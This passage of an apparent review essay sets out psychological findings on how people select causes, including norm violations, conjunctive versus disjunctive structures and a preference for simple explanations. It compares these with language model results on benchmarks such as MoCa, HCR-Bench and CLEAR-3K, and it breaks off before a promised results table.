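People attribute the Challenger explosion to the faulty seals rather than the oxygen partly because faulty seals are unusual. A broken rule can make a cause stand out in the same way. The standard demonstration is a story from Knobe and Fraser's *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008). A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take pens, despite the receptionist's reminders. One morning a professor and an assistant each take one. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left. The problem would not have arisen if either had left the pen, yet people tend to say the professor caused it.

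Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, review studies that change the story. If professors are allowed to take pens too, people are less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. Professors take pens just as often in that version, so the difference must come from the prescriptive norm (what people are supposed to do) and not the statistical norm (what usually happens). The two norms conflict in another version, where assistants are allowed to take pens but never do, while professors are not allowed to but always do. People still mostly picked the professor as the cause.

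A norm can also affect how people judge a cause that complies with it. In one experiment, Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads and two dice add up to more than a certain number. People were less inclined to say that Alex won because of the coin when the dice had to total more than 11, which takes a double six, than when they had to total more than 2. The coin was equally likely to land heads in both versions. The difference disappeared when either the coin or the dice alone was enough to win.

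### Imagining what else could have happened

The coin game is conjunctive if Alex needs both the coin and the dice, and disjunctive if either is enough. Icard and colleagues proposed a formula to explain why this difference matters. They suggest that people judge a cause by imagining alternatives to what happened, and normal alternatives come to mind more often. In the formula, P(C) is the normality of the cause C, from 0 to 1, which combines how common and how acceptable C is. People judging C imagine it happening with probability P(C) and not happening with probability 1 − P(C).

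If they imagine that C did not happen, they leave the other cause A as it was and check whether the outcome disappears. This is a test of whether C was necessary. If they imagine that C did happen, they let A vary and check whether the outcome still occurs, which is a test of whether C was sufficient. The strength of C is the average result over many such checks:

strength of C = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

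In a conjunctive structure, C is necessary, so necessity is 1. C brings about the outcome only if A also happens, so sufficiency is P(A), and the strength is 1 − P(C) + P(C)P(A). In a disjunctive structure, the outcome would have happened without C because A happened too, so necessity is 0. C is enough by itself, so sufficiency is 1, and the strength is P(C). The table shows the results for two causes, one with a normality of 0.1 and the other 0.9.

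| Cause | Conjunctive | Disjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal (0.1) | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Normal (0.9) | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

In the pen story, people thinking about the professor mostly imagine him not taking a pen, in which case there is no problem. When they think about the assistant, they mostly imagine the assistant taking a pen as usual, and whether that leads to a problem depends on the professor, who would normally not take one. The professor therefore gets the higher score.

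The prediction in the disjunctive column was new. If people simply blamed whoever broke a rule, they would pick the rule-breaker in both structures, or at least not prefer the rule-follower in either. Icard and colleagues tested the prediction with stories about Suzy, who always follows the rules, and Billy, who sometimes breaks one. In one story, both enter a room with a motion detector, and Billy either is or is not supposed to be there. The detector goes off if it senses two people in the conjunctive version, or at least one in the disjunctive version. People rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy caused the detector to go off. A second experiment used statistical norms, such as an unlikely roll of the dice.

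| Norm | Structure | Rating when the cause broke the norm | Rating when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive (426 people) | Conjunctive | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Prescriptive | Disjunctive | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Statistical (370 people) | Conjunctive | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Statistical | Disjunctive | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The effects all go in the predicted direction, but their sizes don't match the formula. Suzy's behaviour was the same throughout, so only P(C) changed. In a disjunctive structure, a change in P(C) changes the strength by the same amount. In a conjunctive structure, it changes the strength by that amount multiplied by 1 − P(A), which can't be larger. A broken norm should therefore matter at least as much in the disjunctive stories as in the conjunctive ones. But for prescriptive norms, the difference was 0.93 points in the disjunctive stories and 2.24 in the conjunctive ones.

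Icard and colleagues claim only that the formula predicts the direction of an effect, and ratings need not be proportional to causal strength. Blame could also account for the mismatch, because it would increase the effect in conjunctive stories and reduce it in disjunctive ones. For statistical norms, where there is less to blame anyone for, the two differences were much closer (0.78 and 1.00). Icard and colleagues allow that blame may play a part, and they also found a smaller effect in the one conjunctive story with a good outcome, perhaps because people are reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with a good result.

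Other theories explain the effect differently. *Two types of typicality* argues that when people say someone caused an outcome, they mean something closer to that person being responsible for it. Halpern and Hitchcock (2015), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, rank possible situations by how normal they are, which allows one event to be more of a cause than another. In their account, two people who agree about what depended on what can still pick different causes if they disagree about what is normal. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* derives the reversal from what a speaker would say to inform a listener.

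Blame can't be the whole story, because adults show the same pattern when there is nobody to blame. Ozdemir and Walker, in *Does normality influence children's causal selections?*, showed people a box that played music when stars on top of it were spinning. One kind of star always spun when turned on, while another did so only half the time. When the box needed both stars to spin, 78% of adults picked the unreliable star as the reason for an outcome that both had caused. When one star was enough, 79% picked the reliable one. (The percentages include versions in which the stars failed and the box stayed silent.)

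Children aged five to seven picked the normal cause in both conjunctive and disjunctive structures, with one exception among 32. Yet in an earlier study that used a simplified pen story with animals, five-year-olds picked the hedgehog that broke the rule over the bear that followed it. A preference for rule-breakers can evidently exist without the adult pattern, in which the preferred cause reverses between the two structures. The same could be true of a language model, which may have been trained on many texts about people being blamed for breaking rules. Testing for the reversal is therefore a better way to find out whether a model selects causes as adults do than using the pen story alone.

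### Giving the old experiments to models

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, gave models 144 stories about causes, taken from 20 papers, that researchers had written for experiments of this kind. They also asked 25 people a yes-or-no question about each story. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who is not allowed on, climbs up, and the horse breaks. The question is whether Billy caused it to break.

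Nie and colleagues classed a story as "yes" if more than 60% of people answered yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and ambiguous otherwise, which gave 48 yes stories, 50 no stories and 46 ambiguous ones. They sorted the models' answers into the same three classes. GPT-4 agreed with people most often, on 43.1% of the stories, and the other models agreed on between 31.2% and 41.3%. Even GPT-4 did only a little better than a model that always answered "no", which would have agreed with people on 34.7%.

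Some of the disagreement may come from having only 25 people judge each story. If the population were evenly split on a story, 25 people would still give a clear yes or no about 23% of the time. However, GPT-4 also did badly on the 98 stories with a clear human answer. Nie and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve, which is roughly the chance that a model leans more towards "yes" on a randomly chosen yes story than on a randomly chosen no story. Guessing would score 0.5. GPT-4 scored 0.61, and text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, scored highest, at 0.67.

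The larger models had usually understood the stories. Nie and colleagues asked each of four models to explain its answers to ten causal stories it had got wrong. The small model text-curie-001 misstated the facts of eight stories, while GPT-4 misstated none. After seeing a few examples, text-davinci-002, another version of GPT-3.5, could identify features such as a broken norm with 85.5% accuracy. These models could apparently recognise the features that affect human judgements but did not give them the same weight as people do.

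### What a broken norm adds

To estimate those weights, Nie and colleagues used the average marginal component effect, a measure from surveys in which people choose between options with many features. For abnormality, it is a difference between two averages:

effect = average share of "yes" when the event is abnormal − average share of "yes" when it is normal

Nie and colleagues found an effect of about 25 points for people, which is the difference there would be if people said yes 60% of the time about abnormal events and 35% of the time about normal ones. For a model, they used the probability it gave to "yes" instead of the share of people who said yes. They also calculated the effect separately for six features, including whether the event was an action or an omission and whether the agent knew what would happen.

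Abnormality had a larger effect on text-davinci-003 than on people. The smaller models showed no preference for abnormal events. People were also more likely to call an event a cause when it broke a prescriptive norm than when it broke a statistical one. GPT-4 and an early version of Claude showed the same tendency, but text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT showed the opposite. Because text-davinci-002 matched people where text-davinci-003 did not, Nie and colleagues conclude that training methods can change which kind of norm a model weights more heavily.

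These effects are easy to interpret when researchers assign features at random and keep everything else the same. The stories in MoCa came from many papers, so those about abnormal events may differ from the others in topic, length or severity. Any of these differences could cause a gap between a model and people, even though both read the same stories.

Averages can also hide the reversal that Icard and colleagues found. Suppose three-quarters of the stories are conjunctive and the rest are disjunctive. If a broken norm raises people's share of "yes" answers by 40 points in the conjunctive stories and lowers it by 20 points in the disjunctive ones, the average effect is 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 20 = 25 points. A model whose share of "yes" answers rose by 25 points in every story would have the same average effect, but it would move in the wrong direction on every disjunctive story. Telling the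 model and people apart would require calculating the effect separately for each structure.

### Turning a split vote into a right answer

The causal judgement task in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that developers used for years to compare models, is a similar collection of stories. Of its 187 questions, 141 ask about causes and 46 ask whether someone acted intentionally. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example about a machine that short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery and the red wire is not, but one day both do. This has the same structure as the pen story, except that the norm is about how a machine should work. The question asks how a typical person would answer, so the task tests whether a model can predict human judgements, which it might do without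 sharing them.

Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested six models on this task in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*. DeepSeek-V3 got 69.2% right, GPT-4 66.8% and GPT-4o 62.4%. Questions about intention raised these scores considerably. GPT-4o got 85.2% of them right, but 54.9% of the questions about causes. Human raters averaged 69.6% across both kinds of question, and the best rater scored 100%.

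Zhang and colleagues point out that the average is as low as 69.6% largely because of how the task is scored. The original experiments recorded what share of people said yes, but the task keeps only the majority answer, so "yes" is the correct answer whether 51% or 100% of people said it. If 51% said yes, a person chosen at random has a 51% chance of being right. A typical person's expected score is therefore the average size of the majority, however well that person understands the stories.

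Suppose there are 100 stories, half with majorities of 90% and half with majorities of 51%. A typical person would match the majority on 45 of the first 50 and about 25 of the others, for a score of about 70%. Someone who always gave the majority answer would score 100%, but they would be unusually good at predicting a vote, not better than everyone else at finding causes. A model can therefore beat the human average without being superhuman at causal judgement.

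A model that scores 70% could also be quite unlike a typical person. If it matched the majority on 35 of the stories with large majorities and 35 of the close ones, it would disagree with nine out of ten people on 15 stories, whereas a typical person would do so on only five. The total score doesn't distinguish between these cases, although the original vote shares would. MoCa has the advantage of keeping ambiguous stories separate, so GPT-4's poor result on its clear stories can't be due to close votes alone.

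### Supplying the theory step by step

Zhang and colleagues built a larger test, HCR-Bench, from the questions in BIG-Bench Hard. They removed the questions about intention, along with duplicates and stories that lacked important information, which left 133. They added 30 by asking about a different event in an existing story. GPT-4o then rewrote 155 of these 163 stories six times each, with new settings and characters but the same causal structure and the same right answer, bringing the total to 1,093.

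The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each model unaided, when told to think step by step, and with HCR-Reasoner, the researchers' method for giving models theories of causal judgement.

| Model | Unaided | Told to think step by step | With HCR-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.9 | 62.0 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4 | 63.8 | 62.5 | 71.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7 | 65.4 | 70.5 |
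| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.5 | 64.7 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.7 | 61.9 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.2 | 58.7 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 58.7 | 59.4 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 57.1 | | 69.7 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 55.0 | | 67.2 |

Answering "yes" every time would score 53.8%, and no model did much better than that unaided. But four people who answered 100 of the questions scored only 60%, 66%, 68% and 69%, an average of 65.75%. The best models scored close to that average. Small differences between models mean little, because Zhang and colleagues ran each model once and the 1,093 stories are mostly variations on 163.

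The two reasoning models had the lowest unaided scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reflection does not help without guidance from theory. Another possibility is that reasoning leads these models to apply a strict test, under which an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. By that test, the professor and the assistant both caused the shortage of pens, so a model that applied it carefully would answer "yes" about each and be marked wrong about the assistant.

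Working out causal structure may not be the models' main difficulty. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes small tests in which models had to identify causes in diagrams of events that trigger or block one another. The diagrams contain no people or norms, and the models' answers were often excellent. In one test, Gemini 2.0 Flash could also usually work out what would happen if someone intervened in the diagram. These were not the reasoning models that Zhang and colleagues tested, so the comparison is only suggestive. Reading DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about the pen story and similar stories would be a more direct check.

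In HCR-Reasoner, the model first lists the events and their order. It then decides whether each event was necessary or sufficient for the outcome, whether it broke a norm and whether someone did it knowingly. A fixed procedure turns these judgements into an answer. For example, in a conjunctive structure, where the outcome requires several events together, an event counts as a cause if it broke a norm or was intentional. Otherwise, it counts only if its place in the order of events gives it more responsibility than the other causes.

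One of the stories shows why the procedure can't rely on norms alone. Janet, whose job at a factory includes oiling the machines, forgets to oil an important one. Kate, who works in human resources, notices but doesn't oil it either, and the machine breaks down. Kate broke no norm, because looking after the machine wasn't her responsibility. But the right answer in HCR-Bench is that Kate's not oiling it caused the breakdown, and the procedure gives this answer because she knowingly left it unoiled.

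Most of the improvement came from the last stage, when the procedure combined the judgements. DeepSeek-R1's score rose only from 57.1% to 58.9% after the first two stages, then to 69.7% after the last. GPT-4's rose from 63.8% to 64.3%, then to 71.8%. This fits the finding from MoCa that models can recognise the relevant features of a story but do not combine them as people do.

However, HCR-Bench favours HCR-Reasoner, because Zhang and colleagues used the same procedure to check that the features of each rewritten story led to the right answer. Every story passed, so a model that judged all the features correctly would almost certainly score close to 100% with HCR-Reasoner. The rewritten stories also kept the original stories' answers, and no large group of people judged them afresh. People might well react differently to a broken safety rule in a hospital than to a stolen pen, even if the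 causal structure is the same.

The results on the original BIG-Bench Hard questions are better evidence, because those answers come from human experiments. With HCR-Reasoner, GPT-4's score on questions about causes rose from 62.5% to 74.6%, and GPT-4o's from 54.9% to 70.5%. Zhang and colleagues had studied many of these questions closely to annotate them, so repeating the test on stories they had not seen would be useful.

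The procedure may also be wrong about disjunctive structures, where either of two events is enough to cause the outcome. When both happen at the same time, it compares how responsible each one is, based on norms and intentions, and counts an event as a cause only if no other is more responsible. If breaking a norm makes an event more responsible, the procedure treats Billy as more of a cause of the alarm when he was not supposed to be in the room. Icard and colleagues found that people judge him to be less of a cause in that case.

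### Newer models

By early 2025, the best models' overall scores on BIG-Bench Hard had passed 90%, and *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) introduced more difficult tasks to replace it, designed to test causal understanding among other skills. The high overall scores on the older set are poor evidence that models had learned to judge causes as people do, because a model with 92% on each of the other 22 tasks and 69% on causal judgement would still average 91%.

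Nobody appears to have published results for the leading models of 2026 on MoCa, HCR-Bench or the causal part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Current models are far better at mathematics and programming than GPT-4 was, but the right answers in those subjects do not depend on what most people think. Greater ability could lower a model's agreement with people if long reasoning leads it away from ordinary judgements about causes, but it could also make the model better at predicting how people will answer. A useful test would ask the same model both what caused the outcome and what most people would say caused it.

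### Effort or results

Choosing a cause is closely related to judging how much responsibility each contributor deserves. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues compared people's and models' judgments of responsibility in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (2025). They described a game show in which two contestants try to lift a box. Each contestant has a strength, which is the most force they can exert, and an effort, which is the percentage of that strength they use. The pair succeed if their combined force is at least the weight of the box.

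GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 read 55 such scenarios and rated from 0 to 10 how much credit or blame each contestant deserved. The researchers compared these ratings, and human ratings of the same scenarios from an earlier study, with seven formulas. One formula assigns responsibility by force, another by strength and a third by effort. Three more depend on whether a contestant or the partner could have changed the outcome by exerting different effort. The last averages the effort formula with one of these counterfactual formulas.

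Suppose the box weighs 8. Ann has a strength of 4 and makes 75% effort, while Bob has a strength of 10 and makes 30% effort. Each exerts a force of 3, so their total of 6 is too little to lift the box. More effort from Ann would not have been enough, because even her full strength of 4 would have brought the total only to 7. Bob needed only 50% effort for them to succeed. The counterfactual part of the calculation covers every higher level of effort for each person, in steps of one percentage point. They would have lifted the box at 51 of Bob's 70 possible levels, or 73%, and at none of Ann's.

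| Formula for blame | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Force (10 minus the force exerted) | 7 | 7 |
| Effort (1 minus the effort made) | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Counterfactual effort of both contestants | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Average of effort and counterfactual effort | 0.19 | 0.78 |

The human ratings closely followed the combined formula, with correlations of 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes. People would therefore blame Bob much more than Ann. The force formula fit all three models best overall, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.82 for GPT-4. The models gave similar credit or blame to contestants who exerted the same force, however hard each had tried.

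Comparing the models only with people would have hidden much of this difference. GPT-4's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.90 for successes but only 0.46 for failures. GPT-4o-mini's correlations were 0.89 and −0.11. Force and effort often go together, since the one who tries harder of two equally strong contestants also exerts more force, so a model can agree with people about most successes while judging by something else. When the researchers asked how big a bonus each contestant should get, the models again based their answers on force, while people based theirs almost entirely on effort.

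In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues extended the work on credit and blame to ten models from three companies. Force best described the judgments of seven of them. Larger models generally agreed more with people about failures, although most still judged by force. All ten models predate the current generation and had to answer with a number without reasoning first, so it is unclear whether a current reasoning model would judge the same way.

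These results bear on the norm effect, which Icard and colleagues explain by the alternatives people imagine. A contestant who barely tries breaks a norm by doing less than teammates should, and people readily imagine that contestant trying harder. If models do not use such alternatives, any preference they show for rule-breakers probably comes from something else. But the box-lifting task measures judgments of credit and blame, not of which event was the cause, and a model might use counterfactuals for only one of these.

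Xiang and colleagues suggest several reasons why the models rely on force. People value effort partly because it shows that someone will be a good partner in future, and text from the internet may emphasize results more. The models may also be bad at counterfactual reasoning of this kind, or may be capable of it but not treat it as relevant. The researchers suggest telling a model that the contestants will go on working together. If the model then gave more weight to effort, its earlier ratings would more likely be due to how it understood the task than to an inability to work out what the contestants could have done.

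## How many causes models name, and from which part of a causal chain

In experiments on norms, researchers usually ask about causes they have already chosen, such as the professor and the assistant, so the results don't show how many causes a model would name by itself. Kunz and Kuhlmann's study of GPT-4 doesn't show this either, because its raters recorded only whether an answer listed reasons.

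People may name only a few causes for two different reasons. Someone who knows that a crash involved ice, a bald tyre and a drunk driver may mention only that the driver was drunk, leaving out the other causes without denying them. A doctor who doesn't yet know why a patient is tired and losing weight may prefer one illness that explains both symptoms to two illnesses that explain one each. The doctor is judging what happened, and can be wrong. After settling on a single illness, the doctor may still describe at length how it produced the symptoms.

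People who like hypotheses with few causes don't necessarily like short explanations. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, tested software that explains its conclusions about, for example, whether a ship was fishing illegally. It can explain the same conclusion at several levels of detail, citing only things that played a part in its reasoning. The 123 online participants generally preferred versions that cited more causes, although they didn't want low-level logical steps or facts they considered common sense. Blom and colleagues also describe a study by Zemla and colleagues in which people rated explanations from Reddit and other websites higher if they contained more causal mechanisms.

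### Why one disease seems better than two

The standard evidence that people favour hypotheses with few causes is Lombrozo's (2007) *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*. Participants read about Treda, an alien with sore minttels and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms, and two others cause one symptom each. When participants weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

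That choice could be good reasoning, since catching two diseases is normally less likely than catching one. Lombrozo therefore told another 144 people how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases are independent, the chance of having both common diseases is (610/750) × (620/750), or about 67%, ten times the chance of having the rare one. Seven of the 18 people who saw these figures still chose the rare disease.

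Lombrozo found that people took the frequencies into account but started with a preference for the single disease, as if it were about four times as likely as the figures implied:

odds of choosing one disease = 4 × (probability of the one disease / probability of the two)

The table compares the choices people made with this rule, which assumes that people choose an explanation in proportion to how likely they think it is to be true.

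| Odds of one disease to two | Expected from the odds alone | Expected with the fourfold preference | Chose one disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 98% | 94% |
| 9 to 10 | 47% | 78% | 89% |
| 2 to 3 | 40% | 73% | 61% |
| 1 to 2 | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 29% | 39% |

The preference also affected what people remembered. In another experiment, participants saw the aliens' test results on a screen instead of reading the totals. When two diseases were twice as likely as one, those who chose the single disease estimated on average that 19% of aliens had it. Those who chose two diseases estimated 8%, and the true figure was 7%.

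However, the preference mostly disappeared when people didn't have to work out the combined probability. At odds of 2 to 3, Lombrozo told some participants that 73 aliens had both common diseases, compared with 50 who had the single one. Only 17% then chose the single disease, down from 61%. The share fell only to 46% when participants were asked for the most likely explanation instead of the most satisfying one, without being given the combined figure.

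More recent work questions whether the number of causes matters at all. Lombrozo had suggested that people give simple explanations a higher prior probability, meaning that they consider them more likely before seeing any evidence. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* reports that people's estimates of prior probability leaned towards the complex explanation, because of mathematical errors. People sometimes favoured the simple explanation in their final judgements, but not when the researchers described the complex one more accessibly or when participants had already seen several similar problems. The number of causes stayed the same, so people may just prefer whichever explanation is easier to think about. This would also fit the drop to 17% in Lombrozo's experiment.

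If people do count causes, they seem to count only the unexplained ones, and to prefer explanations that leave fewer of them. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo asked 36 people to choose between explanations of different lengths. In one version, a disease causes Treda's symptoms, and a second disease is one of several things that can cause the first. Participants could say that Treda had both diseases, with the second causing the first, or only the first. The longer explanation got 44% of the choices. In another version, the symptoms require two diseases together, and a third disease can cause both. Here 83% chose the explanation with all three diseases, which leaves only one cause unexplained, over the one in which Treda had caught two separately, which leaves two.

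### Whether models propose the simplest hypothesis

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested models for a similar preference, but had them write their own hypotheses instead of choosing from a list. The questions are about invented categories arranged in a tree, like the one that puts cats under mammals. Some facts about the tree are missing, and the model has to supply them to explain a set of observations.

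In one of the easier questions, rompuses and sarpers are both kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist. All three are rainy. The simplest hypothesis is that dalpists are rainy. A model could instead answer that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy. This also explains all three observations, but it takes three hypotheses instead of one.

Sun and Saparov score answers in three ways. An answer has weak accuracy if it explains all the observations, and strong accuracy if it exactly matches the simplest set of hypotheses. The third score, quality, measures how much work each hypothesis does:

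quality = average uses per hypothesis in the model's answer / average uses per hypothesis in the simplest answer

A hypothesis is used once each time it appears in the proof of an observation. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores 0. In the example, "dalpists are rainy" is used three times, once for each individual. Each hypothesis in the longer answer is used only once, so that answer's quality is 1/3. In an example from the paper, the simplest answer has three hypotheses with three uses each. A model's answer has five hypotheses with 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 uses. Its average is 2, compared with 3 for the simplest answer, so its quality is 2/3.

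Every model scored above 80% on questions with a single missing fact when the tree had one level. Sun and Saparov also wrote questions with several missing facts, which grow quickly as the tree gets taller.

| Levels in the tree | Facts given | Observations | Hypotheses in the simplest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 25.5 | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 6.6 |

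On these questions, accuracy fell from above 80% with one level to below 50% with two for every model except GPT-4o. With four levels, the models explained all the observations at least 20% of the time but rarely found the simplest answer. The reasoning models GPT-5.4 and o3, which Sun and Saparov added in a later version of the paper, did better, explaining nearly all the observations in the smaller trees. Their strong accuracy was clearly lower, though, and fell faster as the trees grew.

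The most common mistake at every tree height was to add hypotheses that the tree made redundant. One model wrote that every gomper is rainy and that every dropant is rainy, although dropants are gompers. Models also reversed rules or repeated an observation as its own explanation. Eight worked examples with trees of the same height helped somewhat on the larger problems, perhaps partly because they showed what kind of answer the researchers wanted. The printed prompts require only that the hypotheses explain all the observations, so an answer with a redundant rule still meets that requirement.

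Sun and Saparov conclude that models fall short of human-level parsimony, but they didn't ask any people to write hypotheses. Three people with graduate-level science or engineering training chose the best of three candidate answers to each of 100 questions, and the quality score agreed with the majority's choice 79% of the time. These people had instructions to prefer concise hypotheses, so the agreement supports the score as a measure of conciseness but doesn't show that people favour concise hypotheses without being told to.

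The models are also hard to compare with Lombrozo's participants, who had the single disease on their list of options and could easily understand it. In a tree with 47 facts, the simplest answer is the hardest to find. If people prefer explanations that are easy to think about, they might well give long, redundant answers here too. A rule such as "dalpists are rainy" also classifies dalpists without identifying what makes them rainy, so the benchmark tests whether models give simple explanations but not how they choose between causes.

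### "Was washing" and "washed"

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, come closer to an everyday why-question. They used 16 stories that linguists had written for experiments on people. In one, Rob is doing the dishes while Alisha waters the plants and starts arranging flowers in a vase. After several sentences about Alisha's terrible day, there is a sudden loud noise. The question is why.

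The stories have two versions that differ only in one verb, either "Rob was washing the dishes" or "Rob washed the dishes". Linguists call this a difference in aspect. "Was washing" presents the action as still going on, so Rob may have dropped a plate when the noise came. "Washed" presents it as finished, which makes the vase a more likely cause. Earlier experiments suggest that readers also keep an unfinished action in mind for longer. People name the dishes more often after "was washing", even though neither version identifies the source of the noise.

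Seven models, GPT-4o and a smaller and a larger version each of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, answered the same question in their own words. The instructions came in 30 versions that differed in wording and layout. Like people, the models named the earlier event more often when it was unfinished (about 35% of answers) than when it was finished (17%). Most models named the unfinished event less often than people did, although the larger ones came closer. About a third of people named the finished event, and all the models named it much less often.

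The percentages for models are approximate, because the averages in the paper's appendix aren't quite consistent with each other. The scoring may also have exaggerated the gap for finished events. One of OpenAI's models judged whether each answer referred to the earlier event, and it was instructed to say no if the answer indicated that the action was complete. For example, if a model answered that the dishes Rob had washed fell off the rack, it traced the noise to the dishes, but the scorer could have marked it as not naming them. Such answers are most likely after "washed", where the models' results differed most from people's. One of the researchers scored 128 answers by hand and agreed closely with the automatic scores, but that agreement doesn't rule out this problem if both followed the same rule. The human figures come from an earlier study, which may have scored answers differently.

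Another complication is that the models had to fill in the missing letters of two words in the story, one of which could be completed as a word from the earlier event. They named that event more often when this puzzle came at the end of the story (39%) than when it came earlier (22%). The late puzzle may have prompted them to mention the dishes because it came just before the question.

The models' answers shifted in the same direction as people's, even though the models often misjudged what the verb implied. In a separate test, a story said that Lena was running down the stairs, and people and models judged whether "Lena not downstairs" was true. People called it true 71% of the time and the models 18%. When the verb described a finished action and the phrase was "Lena downstairs", both called it true 88% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B was among the closest to people on the causal question but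 not on the other tests. The models may therefore have shifted their causal answers without working out that Rob still had a plate in his hands. They could have followed a pattern in stories, where writers tend to use "was washing" for an action that something is about to interrupt.

Although the answers were free-form, they don't show how many causes a model would normally name. The prompt told the models not to add explanations, and the researchers measured how often the models named each of the two events, not how many causes each answer contained. They report figures only for the earlier event, not how often the models blamed the vase, so the low figure for finished events doesn't necessarily mean that the models preferred the later cause.

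### The middle of a chain

A cause's place in a sequence can also affect how strong it seems. In *Chain Versus Common Cause*, Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues asked about 320 people how likely causal claims were to be true, such as the claim that more loan defaults lead to more inflation. Some people read about a chain, in which high interest rates lead to loan defaults, which lead to inflation. Others read about a common cause, in which defaults separately produce inflation and another effect. A third group read only that defaults lead to inflation. The study also used stories about aliens and the criminalisation of sex work.

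GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Luminous, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, rated the same claims. They had to reply with only a single number. The table gives the estimated differences on a 100-point scale.

| | Chain rated higher than the cause alone by | Chain rated higher than the common cause by |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7.5 points | 8.7 points |
| Models | 12.2 points | 3.0 points |

People and the models both rated the middle link of a chain highest. People rated the common cause about the same as the cause alone, but the models rated it roughly nine points higher than the cause alone. The extra causal relationship in the story may therefore explain much of the increase in the models' ratings, whether or not it formed a chain.

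The human result is uncertain. The differences are statistically significant, but Keshmirian and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors of 0.86 and 0.71, which slightly favour no difference. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a real difference and no difference, and a value of 1 favours neither.

The models' results depended on temperature. At temperature zero, GPT-4 rated the chain and the common cause the same. The gap between the two ratings was closest to the human gap at temperatures between 1 and 1.9, and above that the answers became too random. Keshmirian and colleagues measured the gap by how far the ratings in one condition would have to move to match those in the other. This distance tends to grow when answers are more spread out, even if both conditions have the same average rating, so some of the apparent increase in the gap at higher temperatures may be noise.

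Keshmirian and colleagues regard the preference for chains as a bias. In both structures, once someone knows that defaults have risen, learning about interest rates should not change the probability of inflation. But this rule applies when the strength of the link between defaults and inflation is fixed, and the stories gave no numbers. A reader who has to guess the strength could reasonably guess higher when the story describes a longer process. People may see the middle cause as the mechanism by which the first cause works, or feel that it gains strength from having a cause of its own. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

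It also can't show which link in the chain a model would name. Someone might rate defaults as a strong cause of inflation and still explain the inflation by naming the interest rates that started it, just as people explain a poisoning by naming the person who poisoned the food. To find out, researchers would have to ask the models why inflation rose and let them answer in words.

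## Telling a cause from a related fact or a mere correlation

The stories in Keshmirian and colleagues' study stated what led to what. People explaining things in everyday life are seldom told this. They know two facts about the same subject, or have noticed two things happening together, and must judge whether one caused the other.

A preference for causes is easy to confuse with a habit of claiming them without evidence. If someone asks why traffic is bad, a model that answers "because it's raining" shows the human preference for causes over statistics. If it answers "because umbrella sales are up", it shows the same preference but mistakes a correlate for a cause. People make this mistake too, so a model could resemble them in both ways, but only the preference is part of explaining well.

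### Two true statements

*CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2025) contains 3,008 questions from textbooks, exams and teaching websites for grades 9 to 12. Each question pairs an assertion with a reason. One biology question pairs the assertion that the cerebellum controls posture and the coordination of movement with the reason that the medulla oblongata controls coughing, sneezing and vomiting. Both statements are true and about parts of the brain, but the second doesn't explain the first. In a mathematics question, the assertion is that if two angles form a linear pair and one is 70°, the other is 110°. The reason given, that such angles always add up to 180°, does explain the assertion.

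Liu and colleagues asked models yes-or-no questions about whether a reason explains an assertion. In 1,895 questions both statements are true, and the reason explains the assertion in 1,177 of them. In the other 1,113 questions one statement is false, so the right answer is always no. Separating the two sets shows whether a model's errors come from getting the facts wrong or from mistaking a related fact for an explanation.

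The researchers tested 21 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives results for the smallest and largest model in each family, plus Qwen3-14B. The correlation is the same coefficient Kunz and Kuhlmann used, where 0 is chance.

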